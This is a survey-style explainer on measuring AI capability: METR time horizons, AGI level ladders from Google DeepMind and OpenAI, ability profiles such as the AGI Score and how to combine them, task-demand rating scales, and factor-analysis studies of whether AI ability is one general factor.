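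The slowdown was found in a small group of developers working on familiar software with the tools of early 2025, and it may not have lasted. In a follow-up with newer tools, which METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they wanted AI's help with. The trial probably lost the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains, so METR thought the true speed-up could be much higher.

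The first trial is consistent with the time horizons of that period, because the two measure different things. METR times people who are new to a task, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. The developers in the trial knew their projects and could do in a few minutes what might have taken a newcomer an hour. An AI system with a one-hour horizon lacks that knowledge, as a newcomer does. For this reason, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work for an experienced employee.

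METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and produce results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the AI's work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check, which can pass a program that a colleague would refuse to use.

The best recent evidence from inside a workplace comes from the tasks OpenAI's researchers give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents finish without human help:

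| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each band placed at its midpoint on a doubling scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. That is rapid growth, but the October value is still far short of a working week. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. These estimates are crude, especially at 80%, where they rely on extending the curve far below the shortest band.

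In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses this gap as the main argument against forecasts based on time horizons. Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

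The comparison gives strong reason not to read benchmark horizons as predictions about office work, but it is weaker evidence of how wrong those predictions would be. METR didn't measure the long horizons used in the comparison, which extend into a range where METR's earlier task set was unreliable. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. People tend to delegate more ambitious work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or they may learn which tasks to avoid, which would exaggerate it.

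Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks are impossible, which could matter a great deal at 80%. Suppose one in ten of the tasks that researchers delegate can't be done, because the idea doesn't work or the request makes no sense. The system in the worked example would then have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 15 minutes to about 8. If one in five were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however short the tasks. METR's tasks have been checked for clarity and fairness, so its suite should contain far fewer impossible ones. A large gap at 80% may therefore partly reflect how often people ask for things that can't be done.

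Task length also doesn't account for the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. METR's November update included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's data, in which progress has sped up mainly on work that a computer can check.

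Outside software, how long a task takes people sometimes barely predicts whether AI can do it, according to two studies cited by Nguyen and Fithian. Kwa and Cheng (2025), working at METR, found a low correlation between human completion time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether time horizons were sound there. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human completion time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

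The horizon is erratic in fields where task length only weakly predicts success. Suppose a system's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 60%. If the slope is 0.7 per doubling of task length, its 50% horizon grows from 60 minutes to about 90. If the slope is 0.1, which means that long tasks are only slightly harder than short ones, the same improvement raises the horizon from one hour to more than 16. The second system would seem to have improved greatly, although it had become only a little better at tasks of every length. In such fields, the success rate on a described set of tasks is more informative than a horizon.

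METR is more cautious about its chart than many people who use it. It reports similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, an AI system can have a horizon of a week in one kind of work and minutes in another, so any figure in hours should be given with the type of task.

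## Named levels and ability profiles

A single number, whether in index points or in hours, doesn't show how much a system's ability varies across kinds of work. A ladder replaces the number with a few named levels, each describing what a system at that level can do. A profile scores several of the system's abilities separately.

### Google DeepMind's ladder

Most ladders lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The best known is in "Levels of AGI", a 2023 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They modelled it on the car industry's levels of driving automation. It rates a system on performance (how well the system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it can do at that standard).

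| Level | Criterion | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not AI | Calculator | People paid online for small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
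| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes between Level 1 and Level 2. A system that writes French better than most of the world's population, but worse than 60% of fluent French writers, is still Emerging. Level 0 is for systems that aren't AI, so it isn't really the bottom of the same scale. A calculator is at Level 0 even though it is better than everyone at arithmetic.

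Placing a general system on the ladder would require a broad set of tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Evaluators would give the tasks to the system and to a sample of skilled adults, then find the highest level that the system reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues do not provide the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, though they think the share will be very high but probably below 100%. They call their own placements approximate.

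The share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level is unspecified, and the choice could greatly affect which level it gets. If the share were 90%, a system at the 99th percentile on 89% of tasks and at the 40th on the rest would be Emerging. A system at the median on every task would be Competent, even though the first system would outperform it on 89% of tasks.

METR's overview of AGI definitions also gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of Emerging AGI. Newer models make that placement doubtful, at least for office work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, GPT-5.2 scored about 71%. A median professional would score about 50%, or somewhat more because ties count. But GDPval doesn't test whether a system can learn a new skill or tell when it needs help, so the score is only part of the evidence that the Competent level requires.

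A second scale in the same paper describes how much people leave to the system. At Level 0, they work without AI. At Level 1, AI is a tool that handles small parts of a task. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks, and at Level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms. At Level 4, the AI leads while a person guides it, and at Level 5, it acts entirely on its own. A system's level of autonomy is judged by how people have set it up, which test scores don't measure. More capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. For example, a chess program that beats every human can still serve as a training partner.

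The performance ladder has changed little since 2023. Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", is called "Exceptional" in the paper's latest version, in line with Google DeepMind's safety report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

### OpenAI's stages and the problem of order

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages on the way to AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists short definitions from an internal document, and Quartz gives fuller criteria for the second and third stages. The definitions don't include tests, so the last column of the table below gives evidence that would fit each definition.

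| Stage | Criterion | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Conversational language | Fluent conversation on many subjects |
| 2: Reasoners | Problem-solving like that of a person with a doctorate but no tools | Unfamiliar problems, also given to people with doctorates |
| 3: Agents | Acting on a user's behalf for several days | Long tasks completed without help |
| 4: Innovators | Helping with invention | New results that specialists find useful |
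| 5: Organizations | Doing the work of an organisation | A business or department run without human staff |

OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first tier and close to the second. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the tiers might make the company's progress look systematic and based on metrics. The Edge Singapore, a business publication, described the tiers as a work in progress.

OpenAI later set goals that resemble job descriptions. According to The Decoder, it planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that by September 2026 agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour. This is good evidence that agents do a lot of work there, but weaker evidence that they have reached the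 third stage, because many agents working for an hour each could produce the same total as one agent working for days.

Whether current systems count as Innovators depends on how much help the label requires. A program that finds relevant papers helps a little, but when models designed tests of AI systems for METR, it found no use for them.

A ladder of this kind also assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order. Five abilities, each present or absent, can occur in 32 combinations. A five-rung ladder can represent only six of them (none, the first alone, the first two, and so on up to all five), so a system with any of the other 26 doesn't fit. AlphaFold was advancing biology in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but it can't hold a conversation, so by the wording of OpenAI's criteria it reached the fourth stage without the first.

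OpenAI presumably had general-purpose systems in mind, and some of the order makes sense for them, since an agent that works for several days has to solve problems on the way. But a system doesn't obviously need to be able to work alone for days before it can contribute to an invention.

Google DeepMind's levels don't specify the order in which a system gains abilities, since any tasks can make up the share required for a level. Two systems with opposite strengths can therefore have the same level. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at Levels 4 and 5, but they also warn that a system might become strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning. A system with that dangerous combination could still be rated Emerging overall.

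*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scale, on which a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, such as memory, reasoning and tool use. This prevents strengths from making up for weaknesses, but it also makes the scale even less useful for spotting danger, because a system with one exceptional ability is still rated by its weakest ability.

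### Uneven ability

Researchers call such unevenness "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that perform like experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that the term "jagged intelligence" has been credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Toner writes in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that models keep improving, but the things they remain bad at are "kind of confusing".

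Uneven ability is a practical problem because people judge each other's abilities from a few examples. We normally trust someone who can solve university mathematics problems to do basic arithmetic, but an AI system that can solve them may still fail at arithmetic. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces these surprising failures to missing abilities such as metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking. A student who gets a bad mark can work harder on that subject, but a system without metacognition may not adjust even when it has feedback.

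The experimental evidence about how jaggedness arises comes only from small-scale work. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* trained a network on an artificial task in which each prediction depended on an earlier calculation. The network learned an uneven version of that calculation, which explained some, but not all, of its failures at the final task. This analysis is hard to repeat in large models because researchers rarely know which intermediate calculations a task needs.

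### Ten domains at ten per cent each

A profile records uneven ability directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory underlies most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

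The framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of a total "AGI Score". Each domain's 10% is divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4% for linking new pieces of information, 3% for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3% for exact recall. In a typical question, the system has to recall what it discussed with someone the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave graders to use the best tests available, so that a developer can't reach 100% by training a model on one fixed set of questions.

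| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

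GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores don't show how capable the best systems of late 2026 are. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses scores from the original table.

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but people could still use it on a long project. They work around the gap by giving a model a long record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

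### How much should each ability count?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to give priority to breadth, so excellence in one domain can't contribute more than a tenth of the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) partly defends the scheme. Because the list of domains comes from earlier theory, nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient domain after seeing a system's results. But the theory doesn't settle the weights, which were chosen later for AI. Equal weights are at least easier to justify than unequal ones, since experts who disagree about what intelligence is would probably disagree about which part matters most.

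Weights would make little difference if AI abilities rose and fell together, as they tend to in people, because almost any weighting would then put systems in the same order. They matter more for jagged systems. (Whether AI abilities do rise and fall together is a question for statistics.)

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. An earlier list of the theory's abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one. Merging those two domains would leave nine, and GPT-5's average would rise from 57% to 61% because its two memory scores would count as one. The score also depends on which abilities are included. Hendrycks and colleagues omit physical and sensory abilities such as touch and smell because they want to measure the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, because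 its authors consider the body central to human thought. Under that scheme, a system with full marks for mental abilities but none for sensory and motor ability would get 50%. The AGI Score tests sight and hearing, but a system without touch or bodily movement could still get 100%.

Another problem with adding up domain scores is that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system can earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. A geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, reduces this effect.

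| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 90% | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91 | 79 | 10 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1 | 63 | 1 |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary average doesn't distinguish the first profile from the last, while the geometric mean scores them 90 and 0. Oddly, though, under the geometric mean a gain from 1% to 10% in the weak domain counts for as much as a gain from 10% to 100%.

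Which of these is right depends on whether a missing ability really disables the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. This comparison fits a geometric mean better than the sum they use. But GPT-5 scored 0% for memory storage and could still complete half of METR's two-hour tasks, so the total of zero that a geometric mean would give it would be a poor description.

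Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that averages the results of a range of means, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to the still stricter harmonic mean. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58%, its total in the first version of the table, to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

A single zero would reduce the stricter means to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the results depend on which number is used. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, but it would be about 25% if the replacement were a hundred times larger. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be 3 points higher, while its geometric mean would rise to about 55%.

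Fourati supports the new measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. The new measure's 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This is weak support, because a percentage score on any benchmark depends on how hard its makers chose to make the questions.

### Leaving the profile unsummed

No single way of combining a system's scores suits every purpose. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that a system's best performance matters most where one success is enough, as in the search for a proof or a new drug, while its worst matters most where one failure can be catastrophic. An average is a poor measure in both cases. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers a similar problem for users, who need to know how reliable a system is on their own task but see only its overall quality.

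Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ability profile along with the total AGI Score. They also note that an AI able to engineer pandemic pathogens or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI. Someone worried about either danger would learn more from a system's scores on the relevant abilities than from its AGI Score.

Profiles can sometimes rank systems without any weights. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives some importance to a domain where it improved. But if one system leads in six domains and another in four, the profiles don't show which is better overall. A buyer choosing between them must decide which domains matter for the job.

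Google DeepMind's latest proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also uses a profile. It names ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and people, and reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each faculty. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For tasks that need special training, this is an easier standard than that of the 2023 levels, which compare systems with skilled adults. The median adult in such a sample can't translate Japanese, for example.

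The proposal has no scores for real systems yet, only three invented profiles. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for several faculties, including learning and metacognition. They also have to decide what counts as part of the system. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches, but if it can't, the result may be a poor guide to the product people use.

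### Rating what each task demands

A user can't tell from a score for "reasoning" whether a system will manage a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates tasks and systems on the same scales.

Each of 18 scales has instructions for rating how much a question demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer. A classic psychology puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without their knowledge might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

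OpenAI's GPT-4o used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and then settled their differences. The average agreement between their settled ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions qualified, and Meta's model Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3.

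In the capability index, a benchmark's difficulty comes from the scores of the models that took it. Here it comes from written instructions, so a new model doesn't alter the results of old ones. The mix of questions also matters much less. Llama got 62% of the science questions right. Adding many more copies of the hardest ones would bring that figure below 40%, but Llama's ability would still be 4.3.

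Comparing a system's abilities with a task's demands one by one can explain a failure that an average would hide. In an example from the paper, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. Yet the system's average ability is 2.25, well above the task's average demand of 1.25.

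The ratings also help assess a benchmark's construct validity by showing which abilities it measures. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time had questions so similar in difficulty that they could hardly separate stronger models from weaker ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the scales predicted the performance of 15 models. For each model, they trained a standard statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They then measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored 84% on new questions from tasks it had seen in training, 81% on new tasks, and 75% on new benchmarks.

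A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also achieved 84% on familiar tasks, but it achieved 79% on new ones and did much worse on new benchmarks. Its training took 300 hours on a specialised chip for each model studied, compared with four seconds for the program that used ratings. The advantage of the ratings is therefore that they can predict performance on unfamiliar work with little computation, although at 75% many of those predictions will still be wrong.

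These results support the task ratings more directly than the ability profiles, because the program learned from each model's successes and failures, not from its 18 ability scores. The questions were all text, and the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, already often succeeded at demand level 5, so today's systems would need harder questions. Zhou and colleagues disagree with *A Definition of AGI* about which abilities belong in a profile. They think working memory and processing speed, which make up a fifth of the AGI Score, aren't very informative about machines. Their own list may be longer than necessary, since using only six of the ratings gave predictions of comparable accuracy.

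## Whether AI systems differ along one dimension or several

Six of Zhou and colleagues' ratings may have worked about as well as all 18 because many of the abilities behind them rise and fall together. If that is true of AI abilities in general, summarizing each model with a single number would lose little information. Researchers can check this by measuring how scores on different tests correlate.

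### Correlations, factors and when to stop

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations a positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, the general factor, explains it.

Factor analysis looks for such variables in a table of scores. In the simplest version, with everything on a standard scale, each score has two parts:

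score = loading × general factor + a part specific to the test

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.95, they have something else in common, such as vocabulary, which a second factor can represent.

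Extra factors always improve the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Kaiser's rule gives each test an equal share of the total variation and keeps every factor that accounts for more than one share. Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same size and keeps only factors that account for more variation than the corresponding factors in the random tables. Other rules weigh fit against simplicity, or add factors until they account for a chosen percentage of the variation. These rules often give different answers, so the number of dimensions a study reports depends partly on which rule it uses.

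A general factor also isn't necessarily a cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity produces it. AI models might do well on many tests at once because they work in similar ways, because they learned from much the same text, or because newer models are better at everything.

A small invented example shows how release dates alone can produce a strong correlation:

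| Model | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A (2024) | 30 | 40 |
| B (2024) | 40 | 30 |
| C (2026) | 70 | 80 |
| D (2026) | 80 | 70 |

Scores on the mathematics and translation tests correlate at 0.88 across all four models, but within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at translation.

### A strong general factor, plus three others or eight

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed most of them, mainly because they were too similar to others. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people on a wide range of mental tests. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, whereas the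 usual figure in people is 40% to 50%.

Part of this difference comes from the tests. A model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable, and reliable scores correlate more strongly. On the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered fewer abilities than a full intelligence test, omitting spatial ability, for example, so Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". They had also expected four narrower factors, taken from the same theory of human abilities as the AGI Score, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

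Other researchers have kept more factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) kept three for 29 models and 27 tasks, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning, for 60 models and 44 tasks. They used Kaiser's rule and required the factors to account for 85% of the variation, but they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

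These results are compatible with a strong general factor, because the narrower factors can correlate with one another. In the three-factor study, comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. The study's statistical fit was poor, which is unsurprising with 29 models, but it found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. A single number would not show this difference. Maimon and colleagues also describe two models that had almost the same rating from human voters (1322 and 1316) but quite different strengths.

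### How much of the factor is size or date

In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's general ability correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that a general factor of this kind is mostly a stand-in for model size.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose puzzles range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. In an analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that largest factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between the groups of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

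Size explains much of the pattern, but a moderate correlation remains after removing its effect. Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory. The main evidence is a revised analysis that includes size and replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-curve. The three largest factors then account for 41%, 36% and 14%, so none dominates. But an analysis with the S-curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Most of the change therefore seems to come from the shape of the curve, so the result is weak evidence that the general factor is only size.

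Release date has a similar effect. In 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, one component still accounted for 77%. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others, unlike the models in the invented example.

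Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived later in 2024. This would be consistent with developers having begun to specialise. However, the later group has only four models, and the best models were already scoring near the top of these old benchmarks. When scores bunch near 100%, much of the remaining difference between models is noise, so scores on different benchmarks correlate less.

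### One factor, but better predictions from several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied much newer models, using scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. One of these is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

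Zhu wanted to know whether economic benchmarks measure anything that a general index misses, and fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The first factor carries over 50% of the shared variation | Supported: 74.5% |
| Release date explains at least 30% of that factor | Supported: 50.5% |
| Adjusting for date cuts the factor's share by at least 15 points | Narrowly failed: 14.9 points |
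| The economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Supported, with linear methods |

The 74.5% comes from an analysis with three factors, because a single factor would account for all of the shared variation by definition. Adjusting for date lowered it to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points, which would have passed.

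Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. The first factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation, far more than the 1.79 expected from random data. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 expected from random data.

To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A single index, the average of the other scores, explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

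The advantage of three factors over the single index appeared with the two linear methods Zhu tried, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, three factors did worse than the single index on all four economic benchmarks. Trees need a lot of data to approximate a smooth trend, and they predicted less well than the linear methods even with the single index. The reversal may therefore reflect the limits of trees on 96 configurations more than the structure of AI abilities. Still, the case for several factors depends on the prediction method.

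Clothes sizes help explain how a statistical test can detect only one factor even when a second would improve predictions. Tall people tend to have longer arms and broader shoulders, so clothes labelled with a single size fit most people fairly well. In a small sample, a search for a second "body factor" might find nothing clearly stronger than chance. But a tailor who also knew that a customer had long legs for their height would still predict sleeve length a little better than from height alone.

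The same applies to Zhu's data. Parallel analysis counts a second factor only if it explains more variation than chance would produce, which in a table of 96 configurations meant more than one and a half benchmarks' worth. A weaker pattern can still pass the prediction test, which requires only that extra information reduce errors. So the failure to find a second factor isn't evidence that AI systems differ in only one way.

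The better predictions don't show that economic benchmarks are special either. Under linear methods, using several factors instead of one also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Hiding all four together would better test whether they carry information that academic benchmarks lack.

### People and AI on the same scales

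All these studies compare AI models with one another. A single scale is much harder to defend when people are included. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce these results, because whoever ranks higher on it should do better on both tests.

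A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark weights the four differently:

expected score = guessing score + (1 − guessing score) × σ(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty)

Here σ is the same S-curve as in the original index, and the guessing score is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. The four scales cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks that a system carries out by itself, and older question-and-answer tests. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

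By this measure, the best models of summer 2026 were ahead of all nine human groups on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On long tasks they were roughly level with a skilled generalist, and on abstract puzzles they were probably better than average people but worse than experts. Much of the lead in science comes from broad recall, which helps on these tests, and doesn't mean that the models were better at doing science. People did better on the older tests, but nobody had tested recent models on the ones that best define that scale.

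The four-scale version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-number version, which is good evidence that one scale is too few for people and AI together. The evidence for these particular four scales is weaker. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of scales. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that a new model is probably better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still ranked lower than average people on abstract puzzles.

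The number of dimensions describes a group of test-takers and a set of tests, not a single model, because correlations between tests can only be calculated across several test-takers. Models that learn from similar data in similar ways may differ mostly along one dimension, while a group of both people and models differs along several.

### What the tests have in common

A general factor also reflects only the abilities that its tests measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a position paper from before ChatGPT, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general ability. They argued that no benchmark can represent ability in general, because each is a limited set of tasks that somebody chose. Combining benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If all 12 tests in a study consist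 of written questions, the general factor can't show how well models do at anything else.

Many benchmarks also come with little evidence that they measure what their names suggest. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53% came with some evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 81% relied at least partly on exact matching to score answers. Tests that share material or a scoring method can correlate for that reason alone, and this correlation would appear in a factor analysis as shared ability.

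Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for such problems with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. This is a problem for ability profiles, since tests with different names may not measure different abilities.

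Safety benchmarks that tested the same concept, by contrast, often ranked models quite differently. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A model could therefore look less biased because it was better at reasoning. So even if capability is close to one-dimensional, there is little reason to expect that safety can be measured on a single scale.

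### Using a rough axis anyway

The general factor can be useful even if it partly reflects size and date. Older children tend to be better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic, so the two skills correlate across a school. Controlling for age would remove much of that correlation, but the older children are still better readers. Similarly, newer AI models benefit from better data and training methods. Zhu notes that adjusting for release date removes this real progress along with any other effect of the date.

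Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same period and look at the separate benchmarks. A leaderboard of models released many months apart mostly follows the general trend, which is a good starting point but doesn't help a buyer choose between models released around the same time.

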